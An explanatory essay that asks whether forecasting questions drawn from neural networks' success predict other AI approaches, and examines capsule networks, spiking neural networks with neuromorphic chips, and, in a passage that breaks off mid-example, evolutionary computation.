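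Approaches shouldn't have to meet too high a standard at small scale. If Sutton is right, a general method will often lose to a specialised one at first, so it should be judged by whether it can do something real, such as reading the numbers on a check. Gwern draws a similar lesson from Babbage's unfinished machine. He thinks Babbage should have tried to show that a programmable machine was possible, useful and held back by slow mechanical parts, instead of trying to build a practical one. Others would then have known what to improve.

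Experts can be badly wrong about the missing input. In 1970 the AI researcher Donald Michie reported that a poll from the previous year had found "fair agreement that the chief obstacles are not hardware limitations" in reaching human-level AI. Gwern estimates that the hardware of the time was at least a million times too weak. Researchers also have a reason not to look too closely because, as Luckey said of virtual reality, nobody wants to publish a paper concluding that their field should shut down for 20 years. An advocate's answer is therefore more useful if it includes an amount that others can check.

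If the missing input has a steady price trend, a forecaster can make a rough estimate of the wait:

waiting time = log₂(shortfall) × time for the price to halve

A millionfold shortfall takes about 20 halvings to close, or 40 years at two years each. Someone who had known the true shortfall in 1970 would therefore have expected success in about 2010, close to the date of AlexNet. But Gwern worked out that shortfall in hindsight. An estimate wrong by a factor of 100 would have moved the date by 13 years, which is one reason timing is so hard to predict even when the trend is reliable.

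In about 1990, the last three questions would have had fairly good answers for neural networks. Researchers who asked for parallel machines had identified only part of what was missing, though, because the networks also needed more data. The first question would have been the hardest to answer, because nobody could afford to run networks large enough to see how much they improved.

Cyc would have done worse. Its main input was the time people spent writing rules, which faster computers did not reduce. This judgment could change if a language model could write the rules. Cyc's team tried this with GPT-3, an early language model, in work that Gary Marcus and Cyc's founder, Douglas Lenat, published in 2023. Scientific American reports that the output amazed the team at first but contained crucial errors, such as treating a date as the thing that touched an object. GPT-3 is now several generations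 old, so the result is weak evidence of what current models could do.

### Whether the questions favour the methods already in use

When people say that a method improves with more computation, they usually mean computation on chips they can buy. If Hooker is right that a hardware lottery can decide which ideas succeed, neural networks will do well on the first question partly because manufacturers now design chips for them. The same problem affects Sutton's own examples. He notes that the 1997 chess program used special hardware, so its success depended on somebody building a machine to suit the method.

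One remedy is to measure improvement per operation as well as per dollar. Suppose a neglected method needs a tenth as many operations as a neural network to reach the same accuracy, but current chips carry out its operations 50 times more slowly. The method then takes five times as long. A forecaster who knew this could watch for a chip that runs those operations at least five times faster.

Counting operations helps only up to a point, because it leaves out the time a chip spends fetching data from memory, which can be most of the running time. Researchers also run fewer large experiments on slow methods, so there may be no evidence of how those methods behave at the sizes that matter.

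How much the bias matters depends on how the answers are used. Existing methods do have an advantage, and a forecaster predicting which approach will win in the next five years should include it. Using the same answers to decide which approaches to fund would be a mistake, because an approach's lack of suitable chips would then become a reason not to develop those chips.

### Whether the questions were chosen to fit the winner

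A more serious worry is hindsight. Everyone who proposes these questions already knows that neural networks won and that cheap computing was a large part of the reason. With so many features to choose from, they could easily find four that neural networks had.

Sutton's other cases help a little, since chess search and hidden Markov models weren't neural networks. But he also picked them after they had succeeded, and he lists no method that improved with computation and still failed. Denrell warned about this kind of sample. If many methods that improved with computation failed, a good answer to the first question would be much weaker evidence than Sutton's examples suggest.

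What people wrote before they knew the outcome is better evidence. Sutton published his essay in March 2019, before large language models became the leading method in AI. Their rise fits his claim that computation wins, even if he regards them as an impure case. Michie argued in a 1970 report that Babbage had failed because the hardware of his day made it an "unripe time", so he had the idea behind the third question long before neural networks took over. The question was a good one, but he still passed on the mistaken view that hardware wasn't the main obstacle in his own field.

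A fair test would start with a list of approaches that people were working on in, for example, 1990, including those that have since disappeared. Someone who didn't know what became of them would answer the four questions using only what was published at the time, then compare the answers with how each approach turned out. If the approaches with good answers succeeded no more often than the rest, the questions would be useless for forecasting, however well they fit neural networks.

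## Capsule networks

Capsule networks come close to offering such a test. Their designers explained in print why they expected capsules to beat convolutional networks, then the leading method in image recognition, and other researchers later checked those reasons. Sabour, Frosst and Hinton (2017), at Google Brain, presented the first complete version in *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules*. They argued that convolutional networks had a weakness that could end their dominance.

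They supported this with a precedent from speech recognition, where hidden Markov models had an "ultimately fatal" limitation and lost to recurrent neural networks. They wrote that capsules were at the stage recurrent networks had reached at the start of the century. They had fundamental reasons to think capsules were better, but expected to need many more small insights before capsules could beat a highly developed technology.

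### The problem of viewpoint

A convolutional network uses the same feature detectors everywhere in an image, so it can recognise a shape in a corner where it has never seen that shape. It has no such shortcut for rotation, size or skew. Ten angles, ten sizes and ten degrees of skew already make 1,000 combinations, and designers must either add a version of each detector for every combination or train the network on images of them all. Many convolutional networks also keep only the strongest response in each small region and discard its exact position, which makes it harder to check that an object's parts are in the right places.

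Capsule networks rely on the spatial relation between a part and a whole, which stays the same from every viewpoint. A nose has the same place on a face whether the camera is level or tilted. Once a network has estimated the nose's pose (its position, size and orientation), it can predict the face's pose by multiplying the nose's pose by a matrix, which it learns once and uses for every viewpoint. It can make a second prediction from the mouth, using another matrix. If the two predictions match, the image probably contains a face. They won't match if the features are scrambled.

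### How capsules work

An ordinary unit outputs one number. A capsule is a group of units whose outputs form a vector, which we can picture as an arrow. Its length represents the probability that a certain object or part is present, and its direction represents properties such as angle and thickness. A probability can't exceed 1, so each capsule passes its total input s through a "squashing" function that shortens the arrow without turning it:

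v = (‖s‖² ÷ (1 + ‖s‖²)) × (s ÷ ‖s‖)

Here ‖s‖ is the length of s. An input of length 0.1 shrinks to a length of about 0.01, while inputs of length 2 and 10 shrink to lengths of 0.8 and 0.99.

Capsules in one layer represent parts, and those in the next layer represent wholes. Each part i, with output uᵢ, predicts the pose of each whole j using a matrix W that the network learned in training. The whole's input is a weighted sum of these predictions:

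ûᵢⱼ = Wᵢⱼuᵢ  and  sⱼ = Σᵢ cᵢⱼûᵢⱼ

The weights cᵢⱼ are the shares of its output that a part sends to each whole, and for each part they add up to 1. The network works them out afresh for every image through a procedure called routing by agreement. It gives every pair of part and whole a score bᵢⱼ of zero, then repeats these steps, usually three times:

1. Turn the scores into shares: cᵢⱼ = exp(bᵢⱼ) ÷ Σₖ exp(bᵢₖ).
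2. Compute each whole's input sⱼ and squash it to get its output vⱼ.
3. Raise the score where prediction and output agree: bᵢⱼ ← bᵢⱼ + ûᵢⱼ · vⱼ.

The dot product in the last step is large when both arrows are long and point the same way.

Suppose that an image contains a loop and a stroke, which could form a 6 or a 9. Both parts predict the pose (2, 0) for the 9. For the 6, the loop predicts (2, 0) but the stroke predicts (−2, 0). At first each part sends half its output to each digit. The 9 receives 0.5 × (2, 0) + 0.5 × (2, 0) = (2, 0), which squashes to (0.8, 0), while the two predictions for the 6 cancel out and leave it at zero. The agreement for the 9 is 2 × 0.8 = 1.6, and for the 6 it is 0. Each part's new share for the 9 is therefore

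exp(1.6) ÷ (exp(1.6) + exp(0)) ≈ 0.83

In the next round the 9 receives (3.33, 0), and its length rises from 0.8 to 0.92. The 6 stays at zero, although both parts made equally strong predictions for it.

Backpropagation trains the matrices. The training loss penalises a digit's capsule if the digit is in the image and the capsule's vector is shorter than 0.9, or if the digit is absent and the vector is longer than 0.1. A second, small network is trained to redraw the digit from its capsule's vector, which pushes the capsule to record details. In the trained network, one of the 16 numbers in a digit's vector almost always represented the digit's width.

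### The first results

The 2017 network was small, with 1,152 part capsules and ten digit capsules. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, it had an error rate of 0.25 percent, compared with 0.39 percent for a convolutional network with about four times as many weights. MNIST has 10,000 test images, so the difference was 14 digits. Routing contributed little to this improvement. Using three rounds of routing instead of one reduced the error from 0.29 to 0.25 percent, and without the redrawing network, three rounds were no better than one.

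Routing mattered more when two digits overlapped heavily. Capsules misread 5.2 percent of these pairs with three rounds of routing and 7.5 percent with one, while the convolutional network misread 8.1 percent. Capsules were also supposed to handle distortions missing from their training data. On affNIST, a set of rotated, stretched or skewed digits, capsules scored 79 percent and a convolutional network scored 66 percent, though neither was trained on such distortions.

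Capsules did worse on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Seven capsule networks working together had an error rate of 10.6 percent, about the same as the first convolutional networks tried on the dataset. Sabour and colleagues partly blamed the varied backgrounds, because capsules do better when they can account for everything in an image.

### Whether routing helps

Paik, Kwak and Kim (2019), in *Capsule Networks Need an Improved Routing Algorithm*, compared each of five routing algorithms with a version of the same network without routing, in which all the links had equal, fixed strength. They trained every version three times. The table gives the average accuracy on CIFAR-10, in percent.

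| Routing algorithm | Equal links | 3 rounds | 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CapsNet, the 2017 original | 90.9 | 88.4 | 86.5 |
| EMCaps, by Hinton's group | 93.0 | 92.6 | 92.4 |
| OptimCaps | 93.4 | 93.2 | 92.3 |
| GroupCaps | 91.4 | 91.5 | 90.3 |
| AttnCaps | 93.2 | 70.3 | 42.6 |

Only GroupCaps gained from routing, and its gain was much smaller than the variation between runs. Links of random strength worked about as well as equal ones. Routing didn't help with rotated digits either. The original design, trained on rotations of up to 30 degrees and tested on all angles, scored 59 percent with three rounds of routing and 62 percent with equal links.

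These networks had a single capsule layer on top of a strong 34-layer convolutional network, which may have limited how much routing could contribute. Still, if routing finds the right whole for each part, replacing it with equal links should have made the results somewhat worse, but the replacement mostly improved them.

### Whether the first comparison was fair

The 2017 results also depended on the convolutional networks that Sabour and colleagues chose for comparison. Gu, Tresp and Hu (2021), in *Capsule Network is Not More Robust than Convolutional Network*, found that the convolutional network in the affNIST test was weak. Its detectors covered patches five pixels wide, while those in the capsule network covered nine. When both used five-pixel patches, the capsule network's lead fell from 13 points to about four. The original convolutional network also lacked a common final step that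 averages each feature over the whole image. Gu and colleagues built a simple convolutional network with this step and nine-pixel patches. It scored 94 percent on affNIST, 15 points more than the capsule network, with fewer than half as many weights.

On overlapping digits, another plain convolutional network with larger patches scored 97.1 percent, while capsules scored 95.2 percent. Routing helped the capsules on this task, and removing it lowered their score by about three points. Gu and colleagues also found no single convolutional network that beat capsules on every test. The network that scored highest on affNIST did much worse on overlapping digits because it averages over the whole image, which mixes the two digits together.

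Hinton and colleagues had meanwhile kept revising the design. EMCaps (2018) separated the probability that an object is present from its pose. Stacked Capsule Autoencoders (2019) and Flow Capsules (2021) concentrated on finding better parts. In Gu and colleagues' comparison on affNIST, EMCaps scored 93.1 percent and the stacked version 92.2. The revisions had removed most of the original's weakness but only came close to matching a simple convolutional network. In 2021 Hinton proposed GLOM, a design for representing parts and wholes without routing. Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues (2023), in *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale*, wrote that nobody had implemented it yet.

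### Why deeper capsule networks stop learning

An image of a street has more levels of parts and wholes than an image of a digit, so capsule networks should benefit from extra layers. Mitterreiter and colleagues trained 121 versions of the original design, many of them deeper, and examined what the capsules did.

In experiments, the routing hardly depended on the image. In a network with 16 capsules in most layers, a capsule in the second or third layer effectively had fewer than two possible destinations. The lengths of the vectors also changed more the further an image was rotated or skewed, although they were supposed to stay the same because the same object was still there.

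Many capsules had also stopped working. In the fourth layer of that network, 63 percent were "dead" (their output stayed near zero for every image), and in other experiments the share reached 84 percent. This happens during training because the adjustment to a capsule's matrix is proportional to the capsule's output, and the training signal that reaches the capsule is proportional to its matrix. Once the output and the matrix are both close to zero, neither can grow again. The top layer does not have this problem because the loss acts on it directly. Equal links kept all the capsules in use and gave better accuracy, as Paik and colleagues had found.

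The best capsule network result on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, was 60 percent accuracy, compared with about 90 percent for the leading convolutional networks and transformers (the type of network behind today's language models). The capsule result dates from 2019 and the others from 2021 and 2022, so part of the gap may reflect general progress.

### Unsuitable tools or stronger competition

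*Machine Learning Systems are Stuck in a Rut* (Barham and Isard, 2019) describes the problem that Hooker later cited as a hardware lottery. Software for AI chips relies on a small set of hand-tuned routines, called kernels, and methods that need something else run badly. According to Adrian Colyer's summary (2019), Barham and Isard ran into this while researching capsules, whose operations ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but not on GPUs or TPUs. The tools for generating new kernels were unreliable. In a trial on an ordinary convolution, an hour's search could still leave the code eight times slower than the hand-tuned version. The best solution for capsules was to build them from existing kernels, which meant copying and rearranging about 100 times more data than necessary.

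The other explanation, given by the investor's blog Air Street Press, is that convolutional networks solved the same problems with more data and computation. Engineers could fix many of the weaknesses these networks had in 2017 by adding distorted copies of the training images, and larger networks and datasets dealt with others. Convolutional networks may never have represented parts and wholes as well as capsules were meant to, but they worked well enough that few people had a reason to switch.

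Both explanations assume that capsules worked as intended, but the small tests suggest that they mostly didn't. The convolutional network that won on affNIST had fewer weights and no extra training data, so more data and computation can't explain its win. Slow chips can't explain it either, because both methods ran to completion and were compared on accuracy.

A defender could reply that if capsules needed many small insights, and slow tools made every experiment take several times as long as it should have, researchers may have given up before finding them. This is plausible, but better tools were partly within reach. *How to Accelerate Capsule Convolutions in Capsule Networks* (2021) reports that capsule convolutions ran about four times faster with functions that GPUs already supported.

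Some of the extra computing time also comes from the method itself. The number of operations in routing grows with n²d² for n capsules of d numbers each. In self-attention, which transformers use to decide which inputs to combine, it grows with n²d + nd². With 100 capsules of 16 numbers, and ignoring constant factors, routing takes 2.56 million operations and self-attention takes about 186,000. Routing would therefore take about 14 times as long even on a chip that suited both equally well.

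Experiments could separate the explanations. If tools were the problem, capsule networks should outperform convolutional networks given the same number of operations, or at least improve more as the networks are scaled up. The evidence so far is against this. Mitterreiter and colleagues found that the share of dead capsules rose with depth, and they cite Paik and colleagues' finding that extra depth did not improve accuracy.

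If convolutional networks won through scale, capsules should perform better when training images are scarce and lose their lead as the number grows. Gu and colleagues varied the amount of training data for overlapping digits, and their convolutional network performed better at every amount. That is only one task, and a better test would train both networks on photographs of objects from a few angles and test them on new angles. If capsules also lost there, with few examples and equal compute, the fault would be in their design.

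That is already the most likely answer for the 2017 design. The general idea is harder to judge because capsules have no formal definition. Mitterreiter and colleagues expect similar problems wherever routing divides each part's output in the same way, but they conclude only that the original network was not a sufficient implementation.

### A famous idea that lost its following

Hinton and two colleagues described capsules in 2011, in a system that needed its matrices supplied from outside. *Pushing the Limits of Capsule Networks* (2021) reports that the concept attracted little interest before the 2017 paper. Capsules then became fashionable. Air Street Press quotes early descriptions such as "potentially revolutionary", and notes that when programmers on Hacker News first discussed the transformer, one asked what it could do for capsule networks.

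Capsules are therefore a poor example of an idea the field ignored. Researchers took them up quickly, partly because Hinton had been right about neural networks, and many moved on after seeing the results. The case is better evidence that an elegant argument and a famous advocate may not be enough to sustain interest in an idea. Some work continues, such as *Hierarchical Object-Centric Learning with Capsule Networks* (2024), which builds on the original routing algorithm. Nine years is also a short time compared with how long neural networks took to succeed.

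So far, capsules have been revived, if at all, as a source of components. Gu and colleagues found that the squashing function and the redrawing network helped ordinary convolutional networks learn more meaningful features. Self-attention resembles routing more closely, because in both, the input determines which vectors are combined. But the transformer paper came out a few months before the 2017 capsule paper, so the transformer's success can't count as a revival of routing by agreement.

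## Spiking neural networks and neuromorphic chips

Researchers have been testing spiking neural networks for much longer than capsule networks. Their units communicate in brief pulses, as most neurons in the brain do, and the networks are meant to run on neuromorphic chips. *Digital neuromorphic technology* (Furber, 2023) traces these chips to Carver Mead's group at Caltech in the 1980s. Their main promise is low energy use, which engineers can measure.

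### How a spiking neuron works

An ordinary unit outputs one number per example. A spiking neuron runs over a series of time steps, and at each step it outputs either a spike (1) or nothing (0). Between steps it keeps a running total called the membrane potential. In the leaky integrate-and-fire model, the potential V at step t is

V(t) = λV(t−1) + Σ wᵢsᵢ(t) − θs(t)

sᵢ(t) is 1 if input i spikes at that step, and wᵢ is that input's weight. The leak λ is the share of the potential that remains from one step to the next. If the sum of the first two terms reaches the threshold θ, the neuron spikes, so s(t) is 1 and the potential drops by θ.

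A neuron might have a threshold of 1, a leak of 0.9 and a single input, which has a weight of 0.6 and spikes at steps 1, 3 and 5.

| Step | Input | Potential before the check | Output | Potential afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.54 | 0 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 1.09 | 1 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 |

Starting from zero, this neuron needs two input spikes to fire, and they must arrive no more than three steps apart, or too much of the first leaks away. The output therefore depends on timing, which is useful for sound, movement and other signals that change over time.

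Spikes can represent a number in several ways. In rate coding, the number is how often the neuron fires. Over T steps it can fire between 0 and T times, which gives T + 1 possible values, so 3 steps can encode a 2-bit number and 15 steps a 4-bit number. In time-to-first-spike coding, the neuron fires at most once, and an earlier spike means a larger number.

### Two ways to train with spikes

A spiking neuron's output is a step function of its potential, so gradient descent has no slope to follow, the same problem Widrow and Hoff had.

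One remedy is the surrogate gradient. The network runs with real spikes, but when backpropagation works out how to change the weights, it replaces the slope of the step with that of a smooth curve. A common choice is

slope = 1 ÷ (1 + k|V − θ|)²

where k sets how quickly the slope falls off on either side of the threshold. With k = 10 and a threshold of 1, a neuron at 0.9 gets a slope of 0.25 and one at 0.5 gets about 0.03. Training therefore mostly adjusts neurons that nearly fired or only just did. Because each potential depends on earlier ones, the procedure also has to work backwards through every time step, which takes extra memory and computing time.

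The other remedy is to train an ordinary network and convert it. Engineers restrict its units to T + 1 values, then copy the weights into a spiking network that runs for T steps. Yan, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Reconsidering the Energy Efficiency of Spiking Neural Networks Inference from Analytical Perspectives*, prove that a single spiking neuron can match such a unit if it has no leak and its total input at each step is at least zero and below the threshold. Adding up the equation above over all the steps then gives

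number of output spikes = ⌊Σ wᵢkᵢ ÷ θ⌋

where kᵢ is the number of spikes from input i and the brackets mean rounding down. Suppose that over four steps one input of weight 0.5 spikes three times and another of weight 0.25 spikes twice. With a threshold of 1, the neuron fires 1.5 + 0.5 = 2 times, a rate of 0.5. An ordinary unit with inputs of 0.75 and 0.5 computes the same 0.5.

Whole networks convert almost as well. Yan and colleagues converted VGG16, a convolutional network, into a spiking network for classifying the CIFAR-10 photographs. With five time steps, the ordinary version scored 92.2 percent and the spiking version 91.8 percent. With three, both scored about 82 percent, because three steps allow only four values per unit. Adding time steps improves accuracy but uses more energy.

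Both methods usually need a GPU. *A Survey of Neuromorphic Computing and Neural Networks in Hardware* (2017) called for training algorithms designed for neuromorphic systems instead of adapted from elsewhere. *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (2025) still described training large, accurate spiking networks as an active research area, and reported that many projects train on conventional chips and use neuromorphic ones only to run the trained networks. This limits devices that have to keep learning, because frequent retraining on outside hardware creates a large overhead, according to *Concepts and Paradigms for Neuromorphic Programming* (2023).

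### The case for spikes

A neuromorphic chip computes only when a spike arrives. If 50 of a neuron's 1,000 inputs spike at some step, the chip does 50 operations for that neuron and skips the other 950. Each operation also takes less computation, because a spike always has the value 1 and the chip can add the weight without multiplying.

Neuromorphic designs also save energy by storing weights in small memories beside the circuits that use them, since moving a number from a separate memory can take more energy than the arithmetic done with it. Kudithipudi and colleagues expect further savings from local learning, in which each connection adjusts based on nearby activity, without backpropagation through many layers. They concede that conventional engineering could arrive at the same optimisations, but they think starting from solutions that have already evolved is quicker.

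### From TrueNorth to SpiNNaker2

Mead's group used analogue circuits, in which currents through transistors imitate the flow of ions in a neuron. Furber writes that analogue designs are inherently more energy-efficient, while digital ones behave more consistently and can use the most advanced manufacturing. The largest systems today are digital.

IBM presented TrueNorth in 2014. *BrainFreeze*, a paper on superconducting neuromorphic hardware, lists it as having 256 neurons per core, 1-bit connections and no learning while it runs. SpiNNaker, from the University of Manchester, is more flexible because it simulates neurons in software on many small processors. Intel's Loihi (2018) has about 1,000 neurons per core and can change its connections as it runs. According to Kudithipudi and colleagues, the largest systems built from these chips reached 67 million neurons for TrueNorth, 235 million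 for SpiNNaker and 100 million for Loihi. They put the largest systems built from the successor chips at 1.15 billion neurons for Loihi 2 and 5.2 billion for SpiNNaker2, which the company SpiNNcloud sells.

This growth is impressive, but a buyer can't tell from a neuron count what the machine can do. IBM has moved away from spiking neurons. Kudithipudi and colleagues leave its NorthPole chip out of their timeline because it uses ideas from the brain to speed up neural networks but isn't built around neurons.

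### Spiking and ordinary networks on the same tasks

For years the field had no agreed tests. *NeuroBench* (Yik, Van den Berghe and colleagues, 2023), a collaboration of about 100 researchers from universities and chip companies, proposed a set. One part counts the operations a network needs, regardless of hardware, and leaves out any that involve a zero. The table shows three of its tasks.

| Task | Score, ordinary | Score, spiking | Operations, ordinary | Operations, spiking |
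|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising spoken words | 89.3% | 75.3% | 7.85 million | 73 million |
| Finding cars and people in event-camera video | 0.429 | 0.271 | 248 billion | 38 billion |
| Predicting finger movement, monkey 1 | 0.593 | 0.593 | 3,836 | 276 |
| Predicting finger movement, monkey 2 | 0.558 | 0.568 | 6,103 | 551 |

In the first task, networks trained on 100 words had to learn another 100 from five recordings each. The spiking network did worse and used about nine times as many operations. It needed only 365,000 per step, but it ran for 200 steps on every one-second recording. Its operations were additions, which use less energy than the ordinary network's multiplications, so the gap in energy would be smaller. The spiking network could also need fewer operations in a device that listens continuously. If the ordinary network had to process a full second of sound for each new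 prediction, it would overtake the spiking network's operation count at about ten predictions a second.

The video task used an event camera, whose pixels register only changes in brightness. The "spiking" network was a hybrid whose spiking layers carried out only about 1.5 percent of its operations. Its savings came from its smaller size, and it was much less accurate.

Spiking networks had their best result on the finger-movement task, which was to predict the speed of a monkey's finger from recordings of its brain. The spiking network matched the ordinary one with 11 to 14 times fewer operations, because more than 99 percent of its neurons were silent at any step. NeuroBench doesn't count the work of updating each neuron's potential, but this network had only 52 neurons, so the omission is unlikely to reverse the result. The advantage shrank when Yik and colleagues tried for better predictions.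 A more accurate spiking network needed about 100 times as many operations as the simple one.

### When spikes save energy

Operation counts leave out the energy used to move data. Suppose an addition takes one unit of energy, a multiplication with addition takes three, and 20 percent of an ordinary network's inputs are non-zero. Its arithmetic uses 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 units per input. A spiking network that runs for five steps, with 10 percent of inputs spiking at each, uses only 5 × 0.1 = 0.5 units. But it also fetches a weight 0.5 times per input, compared with 0.2 times for the ordinary network. If fetching takes more energy than arithmetic, the spiking network uses more energy overall.

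Yan and colleagues built an energy model that includes these movements. They compared each spiking network with a "twin", an ordinary network with the same structure and just enough bits per value to represent the same T + 1 levels. They assumed that both would run on a chip with its memory beside its processors, which gives the ordinary network a benefit that advocates often claim for neuromorphic hardware.

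With five time steps, 4-bit weights and 4,096 inputs per neuron, the spiking network used less energy only if fewer than 5.7 percent of its inputs spiked at each step. Yan and colleagues take four steps and a spike rate of 10 percent as typical of well-known spiking networks. They then measured how often neurons fired in real networks and put those rates into the model. An energy ratio above 1 means the spiking network used more energy.

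| Network and task | Steps | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, spiking | Energy ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 photographs | 3 | 81.7% | 82.1% | 0.99 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 photographs | 5 | 92.2% | 91.8% | 1.41 |
| RepVGG, ImageNet photographs | 10 | 78.3% | 78.2% | 2.23 |
| Transformer, sentiment of film reviews | 1 | 68.2% | 66.5% | 1.00 |
| Transformer, sentiment of film reviews | 3 | 90.1% | 89.9% | 1.50 |
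| Transformer, sentiment of film reviews | 15 | 91.7% | 91.6% | 3.76 |

The spiking networks broke even only with so few steps that accuracy suffered. Rate coding is a kind of tally, and binary numbers are more compact. To represent values from 0 to 15, a spiking neuron needs 15 steps, while its twin needs 4 bits. In the transformers about a third of the neurons fired at each step, which is so many that it was cheaper to send every value, zeros included. The energy ratio is then close to

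T ÷ ⌈log₂(T + 1)⌉

or 15 ÷ 4 = 3.75 for 15 steps. A spiking version of Llama-2, a language model with 7 billion weights, came out at 3.79.

These estimates depend heavily on how much more energy it takes to send a spike than a bit in a regular stream. A spike takes more because it travels as a separate message with an address attached. Yan and colleagues assumed it takes 12 times as much, partly from figures for the first Loihi. Under that assumption, the spiking version of VGG16 used less energy than the conventional one in only one of 12 tests. It used less in 11 tests when the ratio was four to one, and in all 12 when spikes and bits took equal energy. A chip that sent spikes using less energy could therefore change the result for image networks, which is the sort of hardware dependence Hooker had in mind.

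Changing how spikes encode information could also help. When Yan and colleagues replaced rate coding with time-to-first-spike coding in the model, spiking networks did better in five of six cases on CIFAR-10 and two of six on the harder CIFAR-100. They calculated this from the activity of existing networks, so it has not yet been shown that networks trained with this code would be as accurate.

Other models have produced better results for spiking networks. Lemaire, Novac and colleagues (2022), in *An Analytical Estimation of Spiking Neural Networks Energy Efficiency*, also tried to estimate energy use without reference to a specific chip, and found their spiking networks six to eight times more efficient than ordinary ones across three kinds of data. Neither group measured a chip running its networks, and their estimates conflict on which type uses less energy, so a buyer has good reason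 to wait for measurements.

### Spiking language models

*SpikingBrain* (2025) presents two of the largest attempts so far, language models with 7 billion and 76 billion weights. Its developers converted existing models, using less than 2 percent of the usual training data. They report that the converted models match many open transformer models.

Neither model is evidence about neuromorphic chips, because the developers trained and ran both on GPUs from the Chinese company MetaX. The smaller model began answering a 4-million-token input (a token is a word or part of one) more than 100 times faster than the comparison model. Most of that gain probably comes from a simplified form of attention, which ordinary networks can also use and whose computation grows in proportion to the length of the text instead of its square.

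The energy claim is also weaker than it sounds. *SpikingBrain2.0* (2026), which describes the successor to these models, puts the 7-billion-parameter model's energy saving at more than 40 times compared with 16-bit multiplication, but calls the saving "theoretical". Many engineers already save energy by running language models with 8-bit or 4-bit numbers, and Yan and colleagues chose that kind of competitor. A 40-fold saving over 16-bit arithmetic doesn't show whether spikes would beat 4-bit arithmetic on the same chip.

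### Energy measured on chips

Some measured results are very good. Kudithipudi and colleagues credit Loihi with an energy–delay product more than 1,000 times better than conventional solvers achieve. This measure multiplies energy by time, so a chip could achieve that improvement by using a tenth of the energy and a hundredth of the time. But the test was a mathematical optimisation problem, so it isn't evidence about recognising images or producing text. *A Comprehensive Review of Spiking Neural Networks* (2023) cites energy savings of up to three orders of magnitude over ordinary neural networks, but that is the best case, and a typical application may save far less.

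Energy results also depend on what the experimenter includes. If a chip draws 10 milliwatts while waiting and 11 while working, the work itself accounts for only 1 milliwatt. Reporting only that figure would understate the chip's power draw while working by a factor of 11. NeuroBench's rules for tests on real hardware therefore call for both idle and active power. They also call for including the energy needed to turn sound or images into spikes, which many earlier tests left out.

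### Why few people use the chips

Kudithipudi and colleagues mostly blame missing tools. Each chip has its own constraints, so programmers must rewrite their algorithms when they switch chips, and no shared software hides the details as PyTorch does for GPUs. Advocates also lack a mathematical proof that the chips are better at any important problem. Quantum computing attracted billions of dollars partly because researchers had proved such an advantage for factoring large numbers, whereas neuromorphic engineers can only cite the brain as an example.

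Dylan Muir and Sadique Sheik were more optimistic in *The road to commercial success for neuromorphic technologies*, published in Nature Communications in 2025. They accept that the field has had several false starts, but think gradient training has become a standard technique for spiking networks and that the move from analogue to digital chips has made products easier to deploy. Both work for SynSense, which sells neuromorphic chips. Their view is most plausible for small networks that process sensor signals, since training large ones is still a research problem.

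Yan and colleagues' results suggest that adoption is low because low-precision ordinary networks already provide much of the saving. If only better tools are missing, adoption should rise as they arrive. Kudithipudi and colleagues themselves say that most users won't switch unless they see a clear advantage. The investors at Air Street Press are more critical, counting "repeated false neuromorphic chip dawns" over about eight years and seeing little practical use to show for the billions of dollars spent.

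The chips also have no market comparable to video games, which funded the development of GPUs. In 2013, *Finding a roadmap to achieve large neuromorphic hardware systems* estimated that the chips for a system the size of the human cortex would cost about $20 million, and recommended putting the technology into commercial products so that their sales would drive progress. In *Building brain-inspired computing*, a 2019 interview, one researcher advised his colleagues to give up on general-purpose machines and build highly specialised systems for jobs such as processing sensor data.

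### The position in 2026

Nobody seems to know how large the neuromorphic market is. *In-Sensor-Memory Computing for Post-Von Neumann Intelligence* cites the research firm Yole Group, which valued neuromorphic sensing and computing at $28 million in 2024 and forecast $822 million for 2029. *Photonic‐Enabled Energy‐Efficient Transparent Neuromorphic Computing Devices* gives $4.2 billion for 2022, 150 times Yole's figure for 2024. The two estimates must cover different things. The first review also describes Loihi as "research-grade", eight years after Intel introduced it.

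Spiking networks have done better than capsules in one respect, because they have an advantage on some small tasks for the reason their designers gave. The network does very little computation when very few neurons fire. This makes it useful in devices that monitor sound or images continuously on a small battery, and a few companies now sell chips for them. This grade of revival is niche use, and it is still small.

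For large models, the record so far is closer to failure than success. Four decades after Mead's first circuits, the biggest spiking language models run on GPUs, and the most careful comparison with low-precision networks favours the non-spiking ones. The question is still open, because that comparison is based on the energy needed to send spikes on an old chip and on an inefficient spike code. Someone could settle much of it by running a spiking language model on a current neuromorphic chip and a 4-bit version of the same model on the best conventional chip, then measuring the total energy each needs for equally good answers.

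## Evolutionary computation

Evolutionary computation is a family of methods that search for good solutions by imitating natural selection. Unlike spiking networks, which still lack suitable chips, these methods run well on ordinary ones. They offer a fairly direct test of the neural network precedent, because in 2017 two industrial laboratories ran old evolutionary methods on large amounts of computing power and compared them with the leading methods of the day.

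### Variation, selection and inheritance

An evolutionary search keeps a population of candidate solutions and gives each one a score, called its fitness. It discards candidates with low scores (selection), then makes new ones by copying the survivors (inheritance) and changing the copies at random (variation). The new candidates therefore keep most of what already worked.

For a neural network, the candidate can be the full list of weights, θ. A simple genetic algorithm, one kind of evolutionary method, copies a parent and adds noise to every weight:

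θ′ = θ + σε

Here ε is a list of random numbers, one for each weight, with mean 0 and variance 1, and σ sets the size of the changes. The algorithm might score 1,000 children, use the best 20 as the next parents, and repeat. Because it uses only the scores, it doesn't need a slope, so it can train networks of step-function units, which Widrow and Hoff could not do.

Ingo Rechenberg and Hans-Paul Schwefel began developing another kind, evolution strategies, in the 1960s. At OpenAI, Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, used a version in which no individual child survives. It tries many random changes to one set of weights, then moves the weights towards the changes that raised the score and away from those that lowered it. Trying each change in both directions gives an estimate of the gradient, the direction in which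 fitness F rises fastest:

gradient ≈ (1 ÷ N) Σ εᵢ × [F(θ + σεᵢ) − F(θ − σεᵢ)] ÷ 2σ

N is the number of random directions. Suppose that a network has only two weights, x and y, which both start at zero, and that its fitness is

F = −(x − 3)² − (y − 1)²

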